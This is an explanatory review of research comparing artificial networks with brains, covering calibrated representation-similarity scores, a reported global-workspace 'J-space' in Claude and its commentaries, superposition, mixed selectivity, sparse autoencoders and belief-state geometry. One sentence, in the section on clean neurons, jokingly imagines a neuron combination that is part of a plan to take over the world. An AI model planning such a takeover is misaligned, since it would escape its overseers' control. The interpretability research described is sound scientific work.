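There is some evidence that the features on which networks agree are also found in brains. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* compared 162 vision models and scored each of their dimensions by how often similar ones occur in other models. Models with more universal dimensions were better at predicting activity in monkeys' IT cortex, with a correlation of 0.74. We would expect this if models and brains both reflect the structure of the visual world. However, another factor, such as better training, could make a model's dimensions more universal and also improve its predictions.

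### Similarity between unrelated networks

Similarity scores could also rise just because the networks are larger. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two ways larger networks get higher scores without being more alike.

A network's width can inflate similarity scores. With enough units and too few inputs, even unrelated activations produce similar tables of similarities between inputs. If two networks with 1,024 units each produced independent random numbers for 1,024 inputs, their raw CKA would be about 0.5. With eight times as many units as inputs, it would be about 0.89. Neighbour overlap has a much lower baseline of k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours compared and n is the number of inputs, and this baseline doesn't depend on the number of units.

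The other is depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each give 144 chances for a high score, and two with 48 layers each give 2,304. Brain-Score's developers choose layers in a similar way, and Hadidi and colleagues use the layer of each model that scores best on the test data.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling. They randomly reassign the captions to the pictures, which destroys any real relationship, and calculate the best score across all pairs of layers. After many repetitions, they find the value τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. The calibrated version of a score s is then

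max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ))

For example, a raw CKA of 0.6 becomes 0.2 if τ is 0.5.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 pictures with text. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration. Correlations for other measures that consider the whole arrangement of inputs fell similarly, but the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks are converging on which inputs are close together, but not on the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, after Plato's student.

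This is less of a setback for Huh and colleagues than it may seem. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) points out that Huh's team had itself found only a very weak trend with CKA. Huh's team emphasised the trend in neighbour overlap, which survived the correction.

### Neighbours and distances

Unlike neighbour overlap, CKA considers all pairs of inputs, not just close ones, and depends on the size of the similarities. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate these two differences.

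To compare the whole arrangement without comparing distances, You and colleagues used minimum spanning trees, which connect all the inputs with the shortest possible total length of links. A tree for n inputs has n − 1 links, and the score is the share of links that two networks' trees have in common. After calibration, this score tended to increase with capability, much as neighbour overlap did. They concluded that convergence isn't limited to local neighbourhoods.

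That conclusion may be too strong. The tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, so at least half of the tree's links are local by construction. Across the 204 pairs of models, the new score had a rank correlation of 0.968 with neighbour overlap, so the two may measure nearly the same thing.

Their evidence about distances is more informative. They gave each shared link a weight that depends on how closely the two networks agree about its length:

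weight = exp(−|log D₁ − log D₂| / τ)

D₁ and D₂ are the lengths after rescaling, and τ here sets the tolerance for differences between them. With τ = 0.1, a 10% difference in length reduces the weight to about 0.39. At that setting, the neighbour score fell to 39% of its original value and the tree score to 35%. Stricter settings necessarily lower the scores, but they also flattened the upward trend with capability. Better networks are more alike in which things they represent as related, but it is much less clear that they are more alike in how far apart they place those things.

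Bangachev and colleagues offer an explanation in which every network represents an object as a sum of a few attributes, so that a wolf is roughly "animal" plus "furry" plus "wild". Networks may represent an object with the same attributes but weight them differently, depending on their training. Objects that share many attributes would then be neighbours in every network, but the distances between them would vary from network to network. If brains also weight attributes differently from networks, neighbour overlap might be a fairer way to compare the two than CKA.

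### What a representation is about

Even a perfect similarity score wouldn't establish what a network or a brain is representing. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) makes this objection to the Platonic hypothesis, drawing on the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose an animal's brain enters a certain state whenever the animal sees a dog, and sometimes when it sees a horse in poor light. If a state represents whatever causes it, this one represents "dog or horse in poor light", and the animal can never be mistaken. To say the animal has mistaken a horse for a dog, we need some other reason to think the state is about dogs.

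Similarity scores have this problem too, because they are based on which states occur with which inputs. If a network and a brain both responded to the same horses in poor light, the match would be excellent, but we still couldn't tell from it whether either had made a mistake.

On one family of views, associated with Ruth Millikan, what a state represents depends on its function, meaning what evolution selected it to do. Nicholas Shea allows learning to provide functions too, so the theory can apply to artificial networks. On both accounts, knowing what a state represents requires knowing how the rest of the system uses it. Landau and Keren therefore recommend asking what the activations contribute to a particular task, and they see mechanistic interpretability as a way to find out.

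They object to the claim that networks are discovering the structure of reality. They allow for a more modest reading, in which networks are converging on the same statistical model of their data. That reading doesn't require saying what a particular state is about, and it is the one the neighbour scores can test.

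## Does a theory of conscious access in the brain also describe language models?

Researchers found the regions for stubby objects in the monkey brain because a network led them to look. Global workspace theory began in neuroscience instead, as an explanation of which information people are conscious of. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, reported that much of the theory also describes Claude.

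### Global workspace theory

Bernard Baars proposed in 1988 that the brain contains many specialised processors for jobs such as vision, language and movement. They work in parallel, unconsciously and largely in isolation. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that broadcasts it to all the processors. The workspace has little room, so pieces of information compete to enter it. A driver on a familiar road may steer without thinking about it while planning dinner. If a ball rolls into the road, the sight of it enters the workspace, and the driver can brake, guess that a child may follow, and describe the ball afterwards.

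Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed a neuronal version, in which the workspace consists of neurons with long-distance connections, densest in the prefrontal cortex and a few other regions. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) describes its best-known signature, ignition. When a stimulus is strong enough to reach awareness, brain activity suddenly amplifies itself after about 250 milliseconds and spreads widely. Activity from a weaker stimulus stays local and soon dies away. At the threshold, the same stimulus sometimes causes ignition and sometimes doesn't, so the responses fall into two groups instead of clustering around an average.

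All of this concerns access, which may not be the same as experience. Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study possible consciousness in AI, explain the difference in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). The philosopher Ned Block argued in 1995 that information is access-conscious if it is available for reasoning, report and the control of action. Phenomenal consciousness, or experience, is what it feels like to be in a mental state. Experimenters usually test what people were conscious of by asking them, which tests access. It tests experience only if the two occur together, and Block thinks they may not.

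### The Jacobian lens

People can usually put conscious information into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) therefore looks for representations that a language model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does.

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, and every layer reads this list and adds to it. After the last layer, a fixed matrix W turns the list into a score for each possible next token. The Jacobian lens measures how a small change to the list at layer ℓ affects the list at the final layer, on average:

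J(ℓ) = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t)

Here h_ℓ(t) is the list at layer ℓ for token t, and t′ is the same token or a later one. The average covers many tokens in 1,000 passages of text. Multiplying W by J(ℓ) gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Activity along a token's direction tends to make the model produce that token, immediately or later.

The averaging matters because a representation can have different effects in different contexts. In a question about how many legs a spider has, a stronger "spider" representation makes the answer "8" more likely. In most other passages it doesn't, but it may well make the word "spider" more likely, so that effect remains after averaging.

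Only about 25 of these directions are meaningfully active at once. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as all the patterns of activity made by adding a few of these directions together with positive weights. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-space accounts for no more than 10% of the variance in a layer's activations.

To test whether the directions affect the model's behavior, the researchers swapped the activations' strengths along two of them. If the activations have a strength of 3 along "spider" and 0 along "ant", the swap makes these 0 and 3 and changes nothing else.

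### Five properties

The study tested five properties that the theory associates with conscious access, starting with report. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" was prominent in the J-space just before the model answered, and when they replaced it with "rugby", the model answered "rugby".

The J-space also responds to instructions. In one test, the model had to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. "Nine" and then "seven" appeared in successive layers, although the model wrote only the sentence. Telling the model to ignore a topic made the topic less active than telling it to think about the topic, but more active than not mentioning it. The paper compares this with the trouble people have when told not to think about a white bear. That parallel is weak, because just mentioning a topic could activate it almost as strongly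 as an instruction to focus on it.

Internal reasoning is a harder test. The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" doesn't contain the word "spider", but "spider" appeared in the J-space, and swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 such questions, swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate step took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer did, which suggests that the model represents the animal first and then uses it to find the number. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that the "spider" direction contains some of the direction for "8", in which case the model needn't be reasoning in steps.

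The researchers tested flexibility by checking whether the same swap worked in many contexts. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But across 16 kinds of question, only 76 of 192 swaps gave the expected answer, and 101 did when the swaps were made at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words.

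The most striking results concern selectivity. Given a passage in Spanish, the model correctly identified the language and named García Márquez as a famous author who wrote in it. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, the model answered "French" and "Victor Hugo", but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Line lengths gave a similar result. To continue a text with fixed-width lines, a model must keep track of how long each line is, yet no numbers appeared in the J-space during this task. Numbers did appear when the researchers asked for the length of a line, and swapping them changed the answer.

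Other directions that encode the same concepts might have worked just as well in these swaps. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues found a direction for each concept without using the lens, by averaging activations over prompts about that concept. They split each direction into a part inside the J-space, which typically accounted for 6 to 15% of its variance, and a remainder, and then repeated two of the experiments.

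| Success rate of swaps | Lens directions | Part inside the J-space | Remainder | Remainder, with the concept's J-space activity held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New item among the model's top five answers | 88% | 59% | 5% | 0% |
| New answer to a two-step question | 60% | 61% | 28% | 6% |

The small part did most of the work, and the remainder had most of its effect by changing the J-space in later layers.

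### What survives without the J-space

The researchers also suppressed the J-space as a whole by removing the ten most active directions at every token across a band of layers. They kept the directions for the words the model was most likely to produce next, so that it could still answer.

With the heaviest suppression, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero. Performance on translation, summarising, analogies, trivia and sonnets fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5. Suppression hardly affected performance on multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment, judging grammar or finding an answer in a passage. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps, presumably because the text then stored the intermediate results.

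This only partly resembles the division between deliberate and automatic thought in people. People can usually answer a trivia question without deliberating if they know the answer, yet suppressing the J-space badly hurt performance on trivia. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that one could define automatic processing in a language model as whatever doesn't need the J-space. But then "automatic tasks bypass the J-space" would be true by definition, whatever the experiments had found.

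The network's weights provide some evidence of broadcasting. In the middle layers, the next processing step amplifies J-space directions up to about ten times as much as random ones. Certain attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, also seem to specialise in copying J-space content. When the researchers injected a concept and asked the model to identify it, disabling the top 1% of these heads cut the success rate from 54% to 9%, while disabling random heads did not reduce it.

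### The commentary by Dehaene and Naccache

Dehaene and Naccache call the study "a landmark in consciousness research". They accept that the J-space is reportable, selective, limited in capacity, widely broadcast and involved in flexible reasoning, as a workspace should be under their theory.

Their commentary isn't independent, because the theory is their own, Anthropic invited them to comment, and they had several rounds of discussion in May and June 2026 with Jack Lindsey, who supervised the study. Dehaene also acknowledges that Claude Opus 4.8 helped with the first draft of the commentary. But the discussions improved the study, because Anthropic's team ran experiments based on several of the commentators' objections.

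One objection was that nobody had demonstrated ignition. In response, the team fed the model blends of two country names, such as 60% of one and 40% of the other, in sentences like "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers, the activations followed the proportions of the blend. From about 38% of the way through the network, they stayed close to one country or the other and switched sharply between them as the proportions changed. This looks like ignition, but the switch appeared in the activations as a whole and sharpened only somewhat more quickly in the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues also cite Janiak and colleagues, who had found similar sharp boundaries in the middle layers of language models. Sharp switching may therefore be common in such networks, whether or not they have a workspace.

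Capacity was another concern, since people can hold only three or four items in working memory and the J-space seemed to hold 25. Many of the 25 were related words, however. When the model read a list of unrelated words, the J-space held only about six across the middle layers at any time, and one or two in any single layer. This is closer to the human figure, but the theory didn't predict either number.

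The anatomical differences are larger. The neuronal theory predicts dedicated workspace cells, whereas J-space directions use the same units as the model's other representations. Recurrent loops sustain activity in the brain's workspace, but a language model processes each token in a single pass from the first layer to the last. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that the sequence of layers, and the reuse of the model's output as input, may partly make up for the lack of loops. If they are right, the theory that covers both systems is more abstract than their neuronal one, and loops are only the brain's way of implementing it. If loops are essential, the J-space isn't a workspace in their sense. The theory is compatible with either possibility, so the J-space isn't a severe test of it.

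They also proposed borrowing tests that researchers use on people and animals. An animal can learn without awareness that one stimulus predicts another if the two overlap, but apparently not if a gap of a second or two separates them, as in trace conditioning. Lindsey suggested an equivalent for language models in which every list that starts with "violin" ends with "river". In preliminary results, suppressing the J-space made the model worse at predicting "river" after a long gap, but not when the two words were adjacent.

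Another experiment tested whether the model could deliberately avoid an answer. The model read a passage about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, then had to name either the country the passage implied or a different one. Removing "France" from the early J-space layers barely affected the model's ability to name the implied country, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to name another. Dehaene and Naccache compare this to how the prefrontal cortex suppresses habitual responses. They also suggest a test with sequences such as AAAAB, where the final B breaks the local pattern but becomes predictable if the whole sequence keeps repeating. In people, detecting the longer pattern seems to require consciousness.

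### A workspace or a working memory

Butlin and colleagues accept that language models have a privileged set of representations available for report and reasoning. They are less sure that these representations form a unified stream, and even less sure that the stream is a global workspace. A workspace in the original sense connects specialised modules, and the study doesn't show that Claude has such modules. They also point out that the lens selects directions with a large effect on later words, so the wide influence of those directions inside the network isn't very surprising.

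Selection can't easily explain everything, however. A direction that merely promoted the word "French" would not turn García Márquez into Victor Hugo.

In another invited commentary, Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reports a partial replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with public weights. His team found that swaps had a weak effect on verbal report, instructions to hold something in mind worked moderately well, and the division into layers was less clean. Tests in which an English word serves as a hidden step in another language replicated well. The poetry and arithmetic tests did not, although he says experimental error or a weaker model may be the reason. On two-step factual questions, swapping the answer worked better than swapping the hidden step, so it is unclear whether Qwen was using the step at all. He suspects that the questions were too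 easy.

Nanda still finds the evidence for some kind of working memory overwhelming, but his explanation doesn't require a theory of consciousness. A network that answers a question in several steps has to store the intermediate results. If many circuits produce the concept "basketball" and many others use it, it is efficient for all of them to use the same direction to represent it, much as programmers agree on a standard format for shared data. He takes no strong position on whether this amounts to a global workspace.

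The experiments support this modest description better than the full theory. Claude and the human brain both seem to have a small set of representations that many processes can use, alongside a great deal of processing that doesn't depend on them. The theory helped researchers find this functional similarity, but they haven't yet found in Claude the competition between modules that is central to the theory.

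The case for a general theory would be stronger if studying the model also taught neuroscientists something new about brains. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) suggests that the human workspace may be more closely tied to regions that prepare speech and action than to sensory ones, since the J-space consists of words the model might produce. But the lens detects only representations linked to output, so it would have found that link even if the model also had another kind of workspace. Dehaene and Naccache propose a more direct test, recording from large numbers of prefrontal neurons to see whether conscious contents are represented by overlapping directions, as in Claude, or by dedicated cells.

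### Did the organisation come from human text?

Anthropic suggests that a mental workspace is "a general solution that intelligent systems arrive at". Claude is a poor test of this because it learned from text that people wrote, so it may have picked up a workspace from them rather than arriving at one independently. CLIP's Spider-Man neuron has the same problem, because CLIP learned from captions that people wrote.

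One way text could have shaped the J-space is that people often write about their own thinking, and a model may reproduce the associations in that writing. When the researchers told Claude not to think about something, the word "damn" appeared in the J-space in 82% of trials, compared with 30% before the model was trained as an assistant. Gurnee and colleagues tentatively interpret this as the model registering its own failure, but they haven't shown that the failure causes the word to appear. In stories, people who try not to think of something usually fail, so the instruction alone might be enough to produce the word.

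Human writing is also the product of human reasoning, and a network may predict it best if its own computations are organised similarly. Or, as Nanda's argument implies, any network that has to reuse intermediate results may develop something like the J-space, whether or not it learns from human text. The study found the J-space in a model that hadn't yet been trained as an assistant, so assistant training didn't create it. But that model had already learned from human text, so the finding doesn't show which explanation is right.

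Researchers could test this by training a network on computer-generated puzzles that require several steps and contain no human language. The lens should work with any set of output symbols. If the network developed a similar organisation, human text couldn't explain it.

### What the study doesn't show about experience

When researchers suppressed part of the J-space, Claude still wrote fluently about what it was like to be itself, but in flatter, more mechanical language. The same thing happened when they asked it to describe how a person feels on opening a letter from someone they haven't heard from in years. The J-space therefore seems to help Claude write about experience in general, which is no evidence that Claude has experiences. Anthropic says its experiments don't show that Claude can feel anything, and that it is unclear whether any experiment could.

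The implications for experience depend on one's philosophical views. Dehaene and Naccache think that being conscious of something is nothing more than having it enter the workspace, so they treat the J-space as evidence of a degree of consciousness, though a very unfamiliar kind. Claude has no body, and its conversations leave no lasting memories in its weights.

Butlin and colleagues call the study the most significant evidence of consciousness in language models that mechanistic interpretability has produced, but they remain highly uncertain whether these models have experiences. One reason is that scientists developed global workspace theory by comparing conscious with unconscious processing in people, which can reveal only what differs between the two. Every participant had a living body and a biological brain in both conditions, so these experiments could not have shown whether experience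 also depends on either one.

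## Is there a shared mathematics of how information is encoded?

A system can encode information in overlapping directions, like those in Claude's J-space, or in dedicated cells. Which it should use is partly a mathematical question, because the answer depends on how many things it has to encode and how often they occur together. Two theories developed for artificial networks address such questions in terms general enough to apply to brains. Superposition is about how many features a group of neurons can encode. Belief-state geometry is about what a system must encode to predict sequences well, and how it arranges that information.

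### Five features in two dimensions

Superposition means encoding more features than there are neurons by giving the features overlapping directions. It works best when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. For example, photographs rarely show both a snail and a trombone, so a network loses very little accuracy if it sometimes confuses the two when they appear together.

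Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated this with a network small enough to draw. It squeezes a list of features x into a shorter list h, then tries to recover the original:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W is the direction of one feature, and the network recovers a feature by measuring how far h points in that direction.

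They gave one such network five features of varying importance but only two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it encoded four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it encoded all five as the corners of a pentagon. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) calls the four-feature outcome partial representation and the five-feature outcome full representation.

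Neighbouring corners of a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, as seen from the centre, so a feature with strength 1 produces a false reading of cos 72°, or about 0.31, for each of its neighbours. For the other two features, the reading is cos 144°, or about −0.81. ReLU removes the negative readings, and setting b to −0.31 removes the positive ones. This leaves the true feature at 0.69, which the network can restore to 1 by lengthening its directions. But the trick can fail when two features occur together:

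| Features present | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the network misses both features and outputs one that isn't there. If each feature is independently present 10% of the time, only about 8% of inputs contain two or more. If each is present half the time, 81% do, which makes the pentagon a poor code.

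Only n directions can be exactly perpendicular in n dimensions, but the number that can be nearly perpendicular grows exponentially with n. If the cosine between any two directions can be as large as ε, a standard proof using random directions gives at least exp(ε²n/4) of them. With 10,000 neurons and ε = 0.1, that is about 70 billion directions, all within 6 degrees of perpendicular to one another.

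A network couldn't use 70 billion features in practice, because small amounts of interference add up when many features are present. Compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from a few measurements, sets a limit. To recover N possible features when k are present at once, a system needs roughly

m ≥ C k log(N/k)

dimensions, where C is a constant. If k stayed fixed, N could grow exponentially with m. But Elhage and colleagues point out that if each feature has a fixed probability p of being present, k grows along with N. The limit becomes

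m ≥ C N p log(1/p)

and the number of features can then grow only in proportion to the number of dimensions. If C were 1, the limit would be about 22 features per dimension for features present 1% of the time, and about 145 for features present 0.1% of the time. Compressed sensing also allows much more elaborate methods of recovery than a single layer of a network, so real networks should fall short of this limit.

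Nothing in these equations is specific to artificial networks. They also predict that neurons respond to a larger number of unrelated things where features are rarer. Elhage and colleagues note that this fits InceptionV1, in which later layers detect rarer things and have more units with mixed responses. They are much less confident that pentagons and similar shapes occur in large networks.

### Mixed selectivity in the prefrontal cortex

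Neuroscientists already had a different explanation for neurons that respond to several things. Many neurons in the prefrontal cortex, which helps control behaviour, respond to combinations of what an animal sees, what it remembers and its current task. Mattia Rigotti, Stefano Fusi and colleagues argued in 2013 that this mixed selectivity makes it easier for other neurons to select the right response.

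Suppose a monkey must reach left for a red light and right for a green one, but a second rule reverses this. Let s be 1 for green and 0 for red, and let r be 1 under the second rule and 0 under the first. The monkey should reach right when exactly one of the two is 1. A neuron that adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold can't compute this from s and r. Each would have to exceed the threshold alone, yet they would have to fall below it together. A neuron that responds to s + r doesn't help either, since it only repeats a sum that was already available. But if another neuron is active only when s and r are both 1, its activity is sr, and

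s + r − 2sr

is 1 in exactly the right cases. There are 16 ways to assign "left" and "right" to the four situations. The threshold neuron can produce 14 of them without the mixed neuron and all 16 with it.

Rigotti and colleagues analysed neural recordings from monkeys that saw two objects in sequence and then had to recognise or reproduce the sequence. The neurons' activity varied along nearly as many dimensions as the number of task conditions allowed. It varied along fewer dimensions when the monkeys made mistakes, although it still contained information about which objects they had seen. This fits the theory, but the loss of dimensions may not have caused the mistakes.

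Overlap has opposite roles in the two theories. In superposition, it is a drawback of encoding many features in few dimensions, whereas in mixed selectivity it spreads a few variables across more dimensions so that other neurons can compute more from them. The theories also differ on which features should overlap. In the toy models, features that often occur together tend to get perpendicular directions. But the light and the rule occur together on every trial, and mixed selectivity is useful because the response depends on both.

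A neuron with mixed responses isn't necessarily evidence of superposition. If one neuron computes s + r and another computes s − r, both respond to the light and the rule, but the directions for the light and the rule are perpendicular and don't interfere. Elhage and colleagues make the same point about the distributed codes that neuroscientists study. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes this case and two others in which a unit can be polysemantic (responding to several unrelated features) without superposition.

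### Recovering the features

Researchers often try to recover overlapping features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activations of the first. It turns an activation pattern x into a longer list f, then rebuilds x from it:

f = ReLU(Ex + c)

x̂ = Df + d

Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ fⱼ

The first term penalises errors and the second penalises activity, as in Olshausen and Field's sparse coding of photographs. Each column of D is a candidate feature.

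In the pentagon example, inputs with one feature lie along five rays from the centre, and an autoencoder with five entries in f could learn one ray for each entry. A researcher who didn't know the right number might choose three entries, which would force some rays to share an entry, or ten, which might divide one feature into several. Nobody knows the right number for a large language model, and there is no agreed definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues prefer to define it as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and admit this is slightly circular.

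The results on language models have disappointed many researchers. *The Story So Far*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that different teams got different features from the same model, and that a feature labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text or to apparently unrelated text. Chris Potts writes in *Methodological disaster zone* that sparse autoencoders do worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts. Claflin argues in *Feature Integration Spaces* that the features remain polysemantic even when reconstruction is very accurate.

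Sparse autoencoders can do well on the usual measures even when the network they analyse has random weights, so good reconstruction and readable features don't show that training created those features. One possible reason is that the input data already contain overlapping sparse features, which a random network largely preserves. An autoencoder might therefore find similar features in a brain and an artificial network because both received similar inputs, even if they compute different things. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses sparse autoencoders to measure superposition in networks whose true features are unknown, so its measurements depend on how good the autoencoders are.

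Neuroscientists have tried related methods on living neurons. Demba Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, describes DUNL, a sparse autoencoder that his group at Harvard developed with two neuroscience laboratories. It treats a neuron's expected activity as a sum of short responses, or kernels, each starting at a particular time. Before an adjustment for the statistics of spikes, this is roughly

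activity(t) = baseline + Σₖ Σⱼ aₖⱼ hₖ(t − tₖⱼ)

Here hₖ is the shape of kernel k, and aₖⱼ is its strength when it occurs for the jth time, at tₖⱼ. Sparseness means that few kernels occur at once. A dopamine neuron's response to a cue can reflect both how noticeable the cue is and how much reward it predicts. Averaging over the whole response mixes the two, but DUNL separated them on individual trials. It also detected when whisker stimulation drove neurons in the thalamus, which relays sensory signals, and distinguished types of response to odours in the olfactory cortex.

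DUNL is useful for analysing recordings, but it provides little support for superposition in brains. It separates one neuron's activity into components that differ in their timing, whereas the autoencoders used on language models look for directions across many units at a single moment. Separating salience from value in a dopamine neuron doesn't show that a population encodes more features than it has neurons.

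Ba himself asks whether the components people label are the true ones. He suggests studying puzzles, games and play, which are structured enough to limit the algorithms an animal or a network could be using. Intervention would also help, but the equivalent of a J-space swap in an animal would require stimulating many chosen neurons at once in a precise pattern, which is much harder than editing a network's activations.

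### Does each neuron have one job?

In his October 2026 essay "Neural Networks Are Already Clean", Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that researchers had been wrong to blame polysemantic neurons on superposition. *Zoom In*, which he helped write, had described an InceptionV1 unit that responds to cats and to the fronts of cars. Cammarata now says the unit detects a V shape. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

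Cammarata's alternative to superposition is recursive generalization, in which a neuron gradually acquires new meanings related to its old ones. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes Cammarata's example of a neuron that detected "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another neuron responded to "pr" and also to some scrambled-looking web addresses and Bengali text, which turned out to contain "pr" words when Cammarata decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali.

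His figures for Qwen3-32B, an open language model, are preliminary. He counts the positive and negative ends of each neuron's range separately, as poles. He estimates roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. For GPT-2 XL, an older model, he judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. In 2023 he had interpreted only 1.7% of the model's 307,200 neurons.

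GPT-2 XL didn't change between 2023 and 2026, so the increase must come from better tools, different criteria or both. Neel Nanda thinks the criteria are too loose. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, he called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", and said several examples still look polysemantic to him. He also doubts that anyone can guarantee that a description of a neuron is complete. The *Hindustan Times* article gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that might be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks.

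The looseness is a serious problem because an imaginative person can find something in common between almost any set of inputs. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, an essay sympathetic to Cammarata, invents a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit and ceramic tiles, then explains that Italy makes all of them. Such an explanation could be a real discovery or just a clever connection. *NeuronScope* (2026) argues that many neurons do respond to several unrelated patterns, and that methods that allow only one description per neuron produce vague generalisations. A fair test would fix each description in advance, use it to predict the neuron's response to new inputs, and include inputs that match the description but look nothing like the original examples.

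Other evidence makes it more plausible that neurons are useful units of analysis. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made verbs agree with their subjects. In another task, where the model had to find a city's state and then that state's capital, small groups of neurons handled the intermediate steps. But a circuit can involve few neurons even if each of them also contributes to unrelated computations.

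Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, superposition could still occur elsewhere in the network. Every neuron in GPT-2 XL adds its output to the residual stream, a list of only 1,600 numbers that the layers share. The model has 307,200 neurons, so they can't all write to the stream in perpendicular directions. If most of them have distinct meanings, the stream must contain heavily overlapping features, so clean neurons could be evidence for superposition in the stream. This wouldn't follow if many neurons write combinations of the same few features.

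For brains, the dispute leaves three accounts of mixed responses, and they make different predictions:

| Account | Which features share a neuron | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Superposition | Unrelated features that rarely occur together | To encode more features than there are neurons |
| Mixed selectivity | Variables that jointly determine a response | To make more responses possible |
| Recursive generalization | Features that are similar from the network's point of view | The neuron extended an earlier meaning |

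Neuroscientists have had an experience like Cammarata's. The cells in monkeys' IT cortex that respond most to spiky objects looked as arbitrary as the cat-and-car unit until Bao and colleagues noticed what the objects had in common. So researchers should count apparent mixing as evidence for superposition only after they have looked hard for a shared property and found none. Each of the three accounts could also be right about some neurons, even within the same brain area.

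### Belief-state geometry

Nobody has an independent list of the features a network should represent. But for a network that predicts sequences, the process that generates the sequences can provide one.

Suppose a source is always in one of two hidden states, A or B. An observer sees only the symbols it emits and at first gives each state a probability of 0.5. The source then emits a symbol that has a probability of 0.8 in state A and 0.3 in state B. By Bayes' rule, the probability of A becomes

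(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 0.73

After each symbol, the source has a 0.9 chance of staying in the same state and a 0.1 chance of switching. The probability that it is now in A is therefore

0.73 × 0.9 + 0.27 × 0.1 ≈ 0.68

The probability of A rises to about 0.78 if the same symbol appears again and falls to about 0.40 if the other symbol appears.

These probabilities are the observer's belief state. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, write the whole update as

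η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾1)

Here η lists the current probabilities, and 1 is a column of ones, so the denominator is the total probability of symbol x. Each entry of T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability of emitting x and moving from one state to another. With two hidden states, every belief is a point on a line, and with three, it is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty.

Shai and colleagues predicted that a transformer trained only to predict the next symbol would contain this picture. They tested this with a three-state source called Mess3, for which the possible beliefs form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. They looked for a linear map from the transformer's 64 final activations to the correct beliefs and found a plane in which the activations closely reproduced the fractal.

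A flexible enough map can sometimes force data into a desired shape, so the researchers ran several controls. The fractal emerged gradually during training. A map fitted on 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%. When the researchers shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the fitted points collapsed into the centre of the triangle. They had also calculated the shape in advance from the source alone.

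A second experiment tested whether the network represents more than its next prediction. The source emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ, and starts again. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, but the network needs it to predict the third. The source has 36 possible belief states, and the transformer distinguished them even though many give the same prediction for the next bit. Distances between the correct beliefs predicted the distances in the network's representation with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-bit predictions. The geometry appeared only in the activations of all the layers together.

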